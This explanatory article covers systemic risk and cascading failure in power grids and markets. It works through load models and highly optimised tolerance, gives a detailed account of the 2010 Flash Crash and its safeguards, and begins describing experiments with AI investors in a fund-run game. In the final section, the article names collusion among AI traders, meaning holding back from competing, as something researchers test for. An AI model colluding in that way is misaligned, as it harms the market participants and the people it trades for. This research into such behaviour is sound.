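# AI optimisation, systemic risk and cascading failure in financial, ecological and infrastructure networks

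## How failures spread, and how optimisation could make them worse

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole network stops working, rather than just one part of it. Economists developed the idea for banking, where the collapse of one bank can bring down others that lent to it, and it applies equally to power grids, supply chains and fisheries. AI systems now make, or help to make, many of the decisions in these networks, including what to sell, how much stock to order and how hard to run a generator. Most of them optimise a number, such as a portfolio's return, a site's uptime or this year's yield. The worry is that many systems, each good at raising its own number, could together make the network more likely to collapse. There are also credible arguments that they could make it steadier. Both views draw on a small body of theory about how failures spread, most of it older than the current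 generation of AI.

### Basic terms

A broken traffic light is a local fault, while gridlock across a city centre is a systemic failure. Writers on finance have made this distinction for decades. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace the history in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and identify Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk as one of the most cited: "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system".

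A cascading failure spreads because each part that fails makes others more likely to fail. For example, when roadworks close a street, drivers move to the next street and jam it, which pushes traffic on to another.

Positive feedback is a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause, whether or not the result is good. A rumour of a petrol shortage sends drivers out to fill their tanks, the queues make the rumour more believable, and the pumps run dry. In a market, falling prices can force indebted investors to sell, which lowers prices further. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute for communication systems in Berlin, classes a system as unstable when only reinforcing or only inhibiting signals pass between its parts and the whole. A system with both kinds of signal can settle into an equilibrium.

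A buffer is spare capacity, stock, cash or biological reserve that absorbs a shock before it spreads. For example, a traveller who allows twenty minutes between two trains can still catch the second if the first is ten minutes late.

Common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many parts because they share a design, a setting, a supplier or an input. If every alarm clock in a house runs off the mains, a power cut stops them all. This is not a cascade, because no clock caused another to fail, but a common-mode failure can start one. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, examined 14 years of records from a North American utility with 614 transmission lines. Two lines failed together in about 8% of the events that began with a line failure, whereas at most 0.2% would be expected if lines failed independently.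 More than half of the pairs met at one substation, and the researchers think breakers there probably disconnect both lines for certain faults.

### The legal sense of "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under Article 3(65), it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the language models behind chatbots. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, into the products that other firms build on the models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A voluntary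 Code of Practice of July 2025 specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

Hacker and colleagues object that the Act defines systemic risk by the properties of single models, whereas finance researchers look for it in the interactions between institutions. They also argue that a compute threshold may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure. A modest program that only sets the charging of half a country's batteries would fall outside the Act's definition, however much it could disrupt the grid. Writers on AI safety often use the term even more loosely. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply it to harms that no single actor intended and that arise as AI becomes part of society, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power and cascading failures across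 infrastructure. The older network sense is the useful one for studying a crash or a blackout.

### Ten power lines

Suppose ten identical power lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 units. At 80 units each, they carry 800 in total. If one fails, the other nine take over its share and carry 88.9 each, so the system survives. If the lines instead carry 92 each, or 920 in total, one failure leaves the other nine with 102.2 each, which exceeds their limit, and they all fail. The system can survive the loss of one line only if each line carries at most 90 units beforehand. In both cases, an inspector would have found every line within its limit before the first failure.

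Zhang and Yağan (2016), in *Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures*, analyse the general case, where lines differ in load and free space (capacity minus load). They prove that the share of lines a system can lose at random and still survive is never more than the lines' average free space divided by their average capacity. The limit is 20% for the lines at 80, or two of the ten, which leaves the other eight at exactly 100. It is 8% for the lines at 92, which is less than one line.

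Zhang and Yağan also prove that total collapse in this model is always abrupt. A slightly larger initial loss takes the system from mostly working to not working at all. In some arrangements, a rising rate of secondary failures precedes the collapse and could serve as a warning. When every line has the same free space, as in the ten-line example, there is no such warning, so a long record of safely absorbing small losses is poor evidence that the system will survive a slightly larger one. Real current does not divide equally among the surviving lines, and they claim only that the model gives insight into the qualitative behaviour of real grids.

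The attraction of running at 92 is plain enough. It delivers 15% more power over the same lines on every day when nothing breaks.

### Chains of failures

Failures seldom take out everything at a stroke. More often one failure leads to a few others, and these to a few more. Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure then causes m others, these cause m² between them, and so on, so that the expected total is

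1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m), for m below 1.

At m = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The formula is worrying because the total rises so steeply as m approaches 1. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 failures to the average cascade, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure. If m is above 1, a cascade may continue until everything that can fail has failed.

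Dobson and colleagues measured this quantity on their utility's grid. They treated an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and within a cascade they grouped outages less than about a minute apart into one "generation". Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped at the first generation. Each outage led to an average of 0.28 further outages, well below the dangerous range, but this average varied a good deal with the weather.

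| m | Expected total per initial failure | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.15 | Dobson and colleagues, cascades without a weather cause |
| 0.28 | 1.4 | Dobson and colleagues, all cascades |
| 0.5 | 2 | illustration |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | Dobson and colleagues, weather-related cascades |
| 0.9 | 10 | illustration |
| 0.99 | 100 | illustration |

The figure for bad weather is probably too high as a measure of spreading, because the one-hour rule counts some line outages as consequences of earlier ones when the storm caused them independently.

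Assuming a constant m is also a simplification, and it understates the risk of long cascades. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, used the same records and found that the longer a cascade has run, the more likely it is to continue. On his fitted curve, about one in six first generations leads to a second, but well over a third of second generations lead to a third. Cascades of ten generations or more made up an estimated 0.5% of all cascades, 1% of those in the afternoon peak hours and 3.7% of those during storms. A grid under strain therefore differs from one under normal conditions mainly in how often large cascades occur, and an average obscures this difference.

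### The argument for amplification

Amplification means that AI makes a system-wide failure more likely or larger than it would be in the same system without AI. The general argument that AI has this effect has four premises, and any of them can be false in a given case.

Many AI systems pursue a narrow metric, a measure of success that counts one party's results but not its effect on the rest of the system. A company that loads its lines to 92 earns income from the extra power, while its customers bear most of the harm from a blackout. This premise is the least contested, and it has little to do with AI, since a human manager on a bonus may have the same incentive. The premise fails where an outside rule overrides the metric. Grid operators, for example, are commonly required to keep the grid running after the loss of any single element. In the ten-line example, such a rule would cap the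 load on each line at 90, however much income the company gave up.

Stronger optimisation then removes buffers that the metric does not reward. Idle cash, spare line capacity and unsold stock all look like waste when there is no shock. A careless manager leaves some of them in place, but a thorough search finds them and puts them to use. How many buffers are removed depends on how often shocks appear in the data the system learns from, and on whether its owner bears the consequences. This claim is about the strength of the search, so it applies to AI more directly than the claim about metrics does.

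Similar systems also act together. Designers usually size a buffer for separate failures. The lines at 80 survive the loss of one or two, but if three go out at once, the other seven have to carry 114 each and they fail too. Hacker and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, where institutions use models with similar training data or designs and the models fail together. The extreme case is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same or closely similar algorithms. Researchers can measure whether models from different suppliers are similar enough to fail together, and nobody should assume that they are.

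Finally, machines act faster than people can correct them. Dobson and colleagues note that grid operators usually complete their actions within an hour, and automatic protection within a minute. People therefore have some time to intervene in a cascade whose generations come several minutes apart, but not in one that ends within seconds.

Financial data offer a partial test of this last claim. Researchers fit price changes with a model in which each change can trigger others, and the equivalent of m is called the "branching ratio". Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated that the ratio rose between 1998 and 2010, as algorithmic trading grew. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise. Using a different description of how each event's influence fades, they found that the ratio for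 a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index had stayed close to 1 for 14 years. In their analysis, bursts of activity were just as inevitable in 1998 as later, but could now develop much faster. Price changes are not failures, and even if the ratio did rise as algorithmic trading grew, that would not prove that algorithms caused the rise. The evidence favours the claim about speed over the claim that machines made markets more prone to chain reactions.

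When all four premises hold, the network has less spare capacity, the initial shock is larger because many parts fail together, and nobody can step in between one generation of failures and the next. The definition still requires a comparison, because ten lines at 92 will fail after one loss whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network chose the loading.

### Highly optimised tolerance

The claim that optimisation uses up protection has a well-known theoretical form. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle coined the term "highly optimised tolerance" for systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well under expected shocks, but that are fragile to unexpected ones. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with an imaginary forest.

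The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which can hold a tree. After planting, a single spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. With random planting, yield rises with the density of trees up to a critical point. Beyond that point the trees join into one connected mass, a single spark can burn most of them, and the yield falls towards zero.

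A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle concentrated sparks towards one corner and placed trees one at a time, each where it added most to the expected yield. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The firebreaks were close together where sparks were common and far apart where sparks were rare, which left large unbroken blocks of trees.

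This design is vulnerable to two kinds of surprise. A single tree in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next block, whereas one extra tree in a random forest hardly matters. If sparks begin to land evenly over the whole grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the large blocks are where protection seemed unnecessary. The parallel with a system that learns from historical records is fairly direct, since the forester also learns where sparks land from past fires.

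In the model, however, fires in the designed forest are on average much smaller than those in a random forest of the same density. A designer can also accept less than the highest yield and use some land for protection against surprises, which Carlson and Doyle describe as common engineering practice. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, including forests. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of it exactly and found that the predicted distribution of fire sizes did not match the one measured in real forest fires. The model is best taken as a proof that high performance and fragility can have the same cause, but it cannot establish how often they do in practice.

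### When the metric includes failure

Newman and colleagues also provide the best support for the main objection to the argument. They first show that simply maximising yield produces disastrous fires with appreciable frequency, even if the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks land just as expected. They then replace average yield with an objective that penalises large losses more than in proportion to their size. Maximising this objective shrinks the largest blocks of trees, and a sufficiently strong aversion to large losses prevents the loss of the whole forest.

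Complete protection from ruin reduced the mean yield by less than 2%. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the mean yield was 0.904 for the forester who cared only about yield, 0.900 for a strongly risk-averse one and 0.888 for a still more cautious one. The optimiser was equally powerful in all three cases, and only its objective differed.

Zhang and Yağan's results support the same conclusion. Models of power grids commonly give each line free space in proportion to its load. With total load and total capacity unchanged, the system survives larger losses if every line has the same amount of free space instead. A program told to maximise the survivable loss would therefore equalise the free space, making the grid safer with the same lines.

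Speed can also help. In the earlier example of ten lines each carrying 92, if one fails, the other nine can hold if demand falls from 920 to 900, a cut of about 2%. No group of people could agree on this cut in the seconds before the lines trip, but an automatic controller might make it. In Darius and colleagues' terms, the controller would supply the inhibiting signal that an unstable loop lacks. People can also destabilise a system without automation, as they did in bank runs before computers existed.

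This is a strong objection, and it seems to defeat any claim that optimisation as such makes networks fragile, but it has limits. Newman and colleagues' forester owns the whole forest, so every burnt tree counts as a loss. In a market or a shared grid, most of the damage falls on others, and a firm can be very averse to its own ruin while ignoring the risk that the network collapses. Somebody responsible for the whole, such as a regulator or a grid operator, has to make firms account for that risk through a rule, a charge or a limit. The cautious forester also still knows where sparks usually land. It is plausible, but only a conjecture, that the same caution would protect against faulty firebreaks and a change in where sparks land. Newman and colleagues also warn that caution could require a considerably greater sacrifice in other models.

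Whether AI adds to systemic risk or reduces it is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. The question is hard to settle because the failures that matter are rare. Dobson estimates that measuring the probability of a large cascade to within a factor of 1.5 takes about 1,000 recorded cascades. The grid he studied produced that many in roughly two years. Market crashes and fishery collapses are much rarer, so much of the evidence about AI has to come from experiments, simulations and single accidents, which are easy to blame on the newest component.

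### Five questions for every case

The same five questions can be put to a stock market, a grid, a warehouse or a lake:

1. What did the system optimise? The answer should be the quantity that the system in fact pursued, which may differ from the one its owners advertised.
2. What did the metric leave out? A cost that falls on other people matters here only if it bears on whether the network keeps working.
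3. What carried the failure onward? It may have been a shared load, a falling price or a common setting, and without some such channel there was no cascade.
4. What part did AI play, as against ordinary automation? A fixed rule that disconnects a machine at a set voltage involves no learning, yet thousands of copies of it can bring down a grid.
5. What stopped the failure, or could have? Candidates include a buffer, a person with time to act, and a circuit breaker, which is a rule that halts or limits activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a set limit.

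## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in about four and a half minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered within about the next 15 minutes. The Dow Jones index of large companies lost about 1,000 points, and no news could explain the fall. The episode, which soon became known as the Flash Crash, is the standard example of automated trading gone wrong. It is unusually well documented because regulators could see which account was responsible for each trade in the market where it began.

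### The sequence of events

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the main reconstruction that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Shareholders can quickly protect themselves against a fall in share prices by selling E-minis. The contract trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

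At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Prices were already volatile, and liquidity, the ease of trading quickly without moving the price, was falling. The order equalled only about 3% of an average day's volume that week, but it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

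At first, the buyers were long-term investors, high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade many times a second and hold very little for long. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell the same thing, or a close equivalent, where it is more expensive.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. High-frequency traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
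| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding. They trade nearly 140,000 in all, about a third of the volume. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. A CME safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
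| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then rises, but many single shares go on falling. |
| About 2:52 | The selling program finishes. |
| 3:08 | Most prices are close to where they were before the fall. |

### Selling a fixed share of volume

The only instruction in the company's program was to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such rules are common, and they make sense because a busy market can usually absorb more selling than a quiet one. A seller who keeps to a small share of the trading should therefore not move the price much.

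The same company had sold at least as many E-minis in one day during the previous year. It had then combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

The economist Donald Marron described the difference as a feedback loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The program's selling raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the program's own trades were too small a share of the volume to make the loop run away unless something else multiplied them.

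In this example, which uses invented numbers, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and a program sells 10% of the previous minute's volume. In the first case, each contract the program sells goes straight to an investor who keeps it. In the second, short-term traders buy and resell it, so it changes hands 20 times within the minute.

| Minute | Program sells, buyers keep | Total volume | Program sells, 20 trades each | Total volume |
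|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 11,100 | 3,000 | 70,000 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 11,110 | 7,000 | 150,000 |

If buyers keep the contracts, the program's sales settle at about 1,111 contracts a minute, but if traders pass them along, sales soon more than double every minute. The outcome depends on the program's share of volume multiplied by the number of trades each contract generates. This product corresponds to m, the number of further failures each failure causes in a cascade. It is 0.1 when buyers keep the contracts and 2 when traders pass them along. With the real share of 9%, sales grow without limit only if each contract changes hands more than about 11 times.

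The CFTC and SEC staff called the passing of contracts between high-frequency traders a "hot potato" effect. In the last seconds before the pause, it produced heavy volume but almost no net buying. Kyle's lecture slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014), also link this volume to the speed of the 9% program. How many times a typical contract changed hands is hard to establish, since volume was also rising for other reasons. The rule's basic fault was that it treated volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, when volume that afternoon rose while buyers disappeared.

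Two facts count against blaming the program alone. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, at roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six or seven minutes, at around 6,000 a minute, while prices were rising. The market could therefore absorb fast selling once buyers had returned. The program was also less aggressive than its reputation suggests. The finance researchers Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the company's trading records, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders, which name the lowest price the seller will accept. The data firm Nanex went further, arguing that the program never sent an order priced to execute at once.

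### What the high-frequency traders did

The closest study of the fast traders is *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). All four authors had worked for the CFTC, as staff or contractors, and their preliminary analysis contributed to the official report. They had data on every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the buying and selling accounts, which numbered more than 15,000 in total.

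"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" sorts accounts by behaviour, since E-mini traders have no official roles. An account counted as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day on 3–5 May but its position stayed small relative to its trading volume. The 16 most active intermediaries were labelled "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, "Market Makers". The 16 accounts took part in 34% of trading volume in the days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. Because the categories were based on trading before the crash, a trader that abandoned its usual caution on 6 May would still be in the right group.

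The researchers then compared the change in each group's holdings every second with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. Ordinary market makers tended to buy as the price fell, which cushions a fall. Over periods of a few seconds, high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. The relationship between holdings and price changes shifted for the market makers while prices collapsed, but not detectably for the high-frequency traders.

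The fast traders also tended to act just before the price moved. They normally accounted for about 34% of the buying that accepted an existing offer to sell, but 58% in the last 100 contracts before the best offer rose. Kirilenko and colleagues think this fits "quote sniping", in which a fast trader accepts a slower trader's offer before the slower trader can update it. They had no data on orders that did not trade, so they could not tell whether the fast traders were reacting to other people's orders or to private information.

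None of this enabled the high-frequency traders to absorb the selling. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500. In the run-up to the crash, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The high-frequency traders added to the pressure by selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the market makers kept theirs until afterwards.

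On balance, the evidence suggests that fast traders worsened the crash by an unknown amount, and gives little support to the claim that they caused it. A 2011 draft of the paper concluded that they did not trigger the crash but that their response to the selling made matters worse. A 2014 draft concluded that they did not cause it but "contributed to it by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants". The published abstract reports only that their trading pattern did not change. These statements are compatible, because a habit of selling quickly into a falling price may be harmless when other people are willing to buy and harmful when they are not. The regressions do not measure how much harm it did, since prices and holdings influence each other and the researchers expressly drew no conclusions about cause.

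### From futures to single shares

Arbitrage spread the fall from the futures market to the share market. When the E-mini became cheap relative to the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought it and sold either the shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that holds those shares and itself trades like a single share. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who probably follow such strategies absorbed most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. Their purchases eased the pressure on the E-mini, but their matching sales put the same pressure on the share market, much as surviving power lines take over the load of a failed one.

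The share market then had its own crisis, which the five-second pause in Chicago did not directly halt. Many firms that normally quote share prices had systems that stopped automatically after sudden price moves so that a person could check for errors. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers just as many small investors' stop-loss orders were arriving. These orders sell shares automatically once the price falls to a set level.

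Some of these orders met "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that firms posted without expecting anyone to trade on them. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

### Fragmented markets

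Menkveld and Yueshen emphasise the links between markets. The same US shares trade on about a dozen exchanges. Normally, arbitrageurs connect a large seller on one exchange to buyers on all the others. If arbitrage weakens, the seller can reach only the buyers on that exchange, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them.

The main evidence is that prices for the same thing diverged before they crashed. In *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (2017), Menkveld reports that the gaps between venues became abnormally large seconds before the fall, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares in the index that crashed most heavily. Quotes for the manufacturer 3M on the BATS exchange diverged from those on other exchanges just before the price dropped. Yueshen adds, in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, that the shares whose prices diverged first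 were also the first to crash. In *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (2012), Madhavan separately found that measures of fragmentation help explain which securities had the most extreme price moves.

This account explains why an order equal to 3% of a day's trading could move the price so far, and why some shares suffered more than others, but not what broke the links between markets. Menkveld and Yueshen's published paper, also called *The Flash Crash* (2019), describes its own evidence as "suggestive". In the regulators' account, arbitrage spread the damage to shares, whereas in Menkveld and Yueshen's, its absence concentrated the damage in a single market. Both can be true, because a link that passes on a shock also lets more buyers share it.

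Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2–6% of the value of its sell order. When the gap between the two prices was widest, E-minis were on offer at more than 1% below the price that buyers were bidding for SPY.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The government alleged that Sarao had repeatedly placed large sell orders for E-minis a little above the market price, and that the apparent glut had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

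Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. They examined every change to the E-mini order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders, to the millisecond. Sell orders did pile up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one, as one would expect from Sarao's method. Imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relationship with later prices. They also argue that nobody could have foreseen his orders having such an effect. However, they cannot rule out that some trading programs monitored the deep orders and withdrew because of them.

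Aldrich and colleagues consider the regulators' explanation sufficient. In that account, the market was already unsettled when a seller executed a large order in a disruptive way. They also compared the day with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the CME handled a then-record number of messages. Message rates on the two afternoons were broadly similar, and the 2011 peak was more dramatic, but there was no flash crash that day, so heavy electronic traffic is evidently not enough to cause one.

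### Why five seconds may have been enough

The CME's safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarts the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day.

The five-second pause gives buyers time to gather before sellers can trade with them one at a time. It also interrupts the loop between volume and selling, because nothing trades during the pause. Five seconds is long enough for programs and traders watching for bargains to act.

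Prices turned almost immediately after the pause, which is strong evidence that it worked. Aldrich and colleagues point to another change at nearly the same moment. Reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and recovery followed. Traders who had withdrawn because they could not trust their data may have returned at that point. The researchers call this finding preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery. Nobody can separate the two effects with much confidence, because there was only one crash and the changes came within moments of each other.

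### Liquidity on good days and bad days

The best-known evidence on how automated trading performs on ordinary days comes from *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its quotes automatically, starting with some shares before others, which made algorithmic trading in those shares easier. The staggered start allowed a comparison that did not depend on which shares algorithmic traders happened to prefer. For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices, so investors could trade those shares more cheaply. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld noted that prices were generally rising in their sample, and they left open whether the benefit would persist in a turbulent or falling market.

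*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders on average traded against an extreme move in a single share on the Nasdaq exchange, and so dampened it. When several shares made extreme moves at once, however, these traders took more liquidity than they supplied. The paper found little sign that they caused the moves.

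Automated traders seem to buffer the market against isolated shocks, but this buffer tends to disappear when a shock hits many shares together, which is the kind of shock that concerns systemic risk. The E-mini's market makers fit the same pattern. They had no formal duty to keep quoting, and the official investigators found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash.

### Price bands, and their test on 24 August 2015

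Within weeks of the crash, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, and later in 2010 they banned stub quotes. In 2013 they replaced the pauses with Limit Up–Limit Down, under which exchanges refuse any trade outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5% either way. If the quoted price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchanges halt the share for five minutes and reopen it with an auction. Under this rule, exchanges would have refused trades in Accenture below about $38, so its price could not have gone straight from $39.98 to one cent.

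Madhavan wrote in 2012 that reforms of this kind would help, but that another flash crash with a different trigger could still happen. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares, US markets opened sharply lower and the Dow Jones dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day, most of them in ETFs. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down about 26% at its lowest, when the index was down about 5%.

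The halts were part of the reason. Firms that trade an ETF work out its value from the shares it holds and protect themselves by trading those shares. With some shares halted and others not yet open, they could do neither reliably, so many quoted very cautiously or not at all. Funds then hit their lower bands and halted too. Some reopened at prices that were too low because the auctions had few buyers. The new band formed around the low price, so a fund climbing back towards its proper value could hit the upper edge and halt again.

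The bands prevented one-cent trades, and the market was functioning normally again later that morning. But the safeguard was designed for one share at a time, and when it acted on hundreds of linked securities, it spread disruption between them. Exchanges later changed how they reopen halted shares.

Market-wide halts avoid this problem because all trading stops at once. In the US, they now begin when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7%. They took effect on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without a collapse like that of 2010. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This was not a failure of the halts, which are meant to give buyers time to arrive and cannot undo the effect of bad news on prices.

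A badly chosen limit can still do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading across the stock market after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule. Investors may have rushed to sell before trading stopped, although shares were also falling for other reasons. Designers of the kill switches that some authorities now propose for AI trading must also choose where to set the limit and how much trading to stop at once.

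### What carries over to AI

The selling program of 2010 followed a simple rule. It did not learn or make forecasts, and it could not adjust to the effects of its own trades. Some of the fast traders may have used more sophisticated methods, but Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts have no access to the programs' specifications. The crash therefore shows that a narrow metric and a feedback loop can bring down a market without AI, but it is not evidence that AI makes markets less stable.

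A program that better optimised the seller's real interest would probably have been safer in one respect. The rule cost its owner perhaps $100 million or more. A system that had learned to get the best total price for the 75,000 contracts would probably have sold more slowly as the price fell, as the company's own traders had done before, which would have reduced the pressure on everyone else.

That depends on the data the system had learned from. On nearly all days, high volume means there are plenty of buyers. A program trained only on such days could arrive at the 2010 rule by itself, and would then be wrong on the rare afternoon when volume is high but buyers are scarce. This is conjecture, but a forester who places firebreaks where sparks have landed in the past has the same weakness.

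The high-frequency traders are the more worrying precedent. Their strict limits on holdings served them well, and there is no sign that they would have gained by keeping a larger buffer for the market's sake. A learning system that maximises a trading firm's profit would have no reason to keep one either. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio of liquidity-consuming fast traders to long-term investors. If AI mainly adds fast traders of this kind, the model implies more crashes, however skilful each trader is.

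## Experiments with AI investors: runs, herding and collusion

The selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash could not learn, so the crash does not show how systems that learn or reason would behave in a market under strain. Economists have begun to study this by building small artificial markets with AI systems as the investors. They have looked mainly for runs, in which investors rush to take their money out; herding, in which investors copy others instead of using their own information; and collusion, in which traders hold back from competing with one another. The results vary too much across kinds of AI and tasks to support a general conclusion about AI investors.

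### The fund-run game

The most detailed experiment on runs is in *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026. An imaginary mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty active investors choose simultaneously whether to leave now or stay until the fund's investments mature, while the other 20 always stay. Each investor who leaves receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that much quickly, and the investors who stay bear the loss.

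An investor who stays receives

(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W) × R₁ × R × θ

Here N is the number of investors (50), W the number who leave, λ the extra cost of a hurried sale (0.25), R₁ the payment for leaving (1) and R the fund's highest possible return (2). The "fundamental", θ, measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The fraction gives the assets left for each remaining investor, which equal 1 if nobody leaves and shrink as W grows.

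Suppose θ is 0.7. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If the other 29 active investors leave, the fund sells 29 × 1.25 = 36.25 of its 50 units of assets, and the remaining 21 investors share 13.75, or about 0.65 each. Staying then pays 0.65 × 1.4, or about 0.92, while leaving pays 1. Leaving becomes the better choice once 27 of the other 29 leave.

With these numbers, leaving is the better choice below θ = 0.5 whatever the others do, and staying is the better choice above about 0.76. Panics can happen between these values, where every active investor would earn more than 1 if all of them stayed, but each does better to leave if enough others are leaving. Each investor's own return is a narrow metric because it omits what leaving costs those who stay. That cost also spreads the run by giving the remaining investors more reason to leave.

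### How the Q-learning agents learned

Anand and colleagues first filled the 30 active places with Q-learning agents. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agents did not know the payoff formula. Each kept a table with one row for every level of the fundamental it could distinguish and two numbers in each row, its current estimates of what leaving and staying are worth. Training consisted of 500,000 rounds, or episodes, with four steps in each:

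1. The agent observes the fundamental and looks up the matching row.
2. It usually picks the action with the higher value. Sometimes it explores, which means that it picks at random. The probability of exploring starts near 1 and falls by a thousandth of a percent each episode, so that it is below 1% by the end.
3. It receives a payoff, which for staying depends on what the other 29 agents did.
4. It updates the value of the action it took, and leaves the other value alone.

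The update rule is

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × payoff

If the agent valued staying at 1.2 and staying then pays 1.4, the new value is 1.22, because the latest payoff has a weight of 0.1 (the learning rate).

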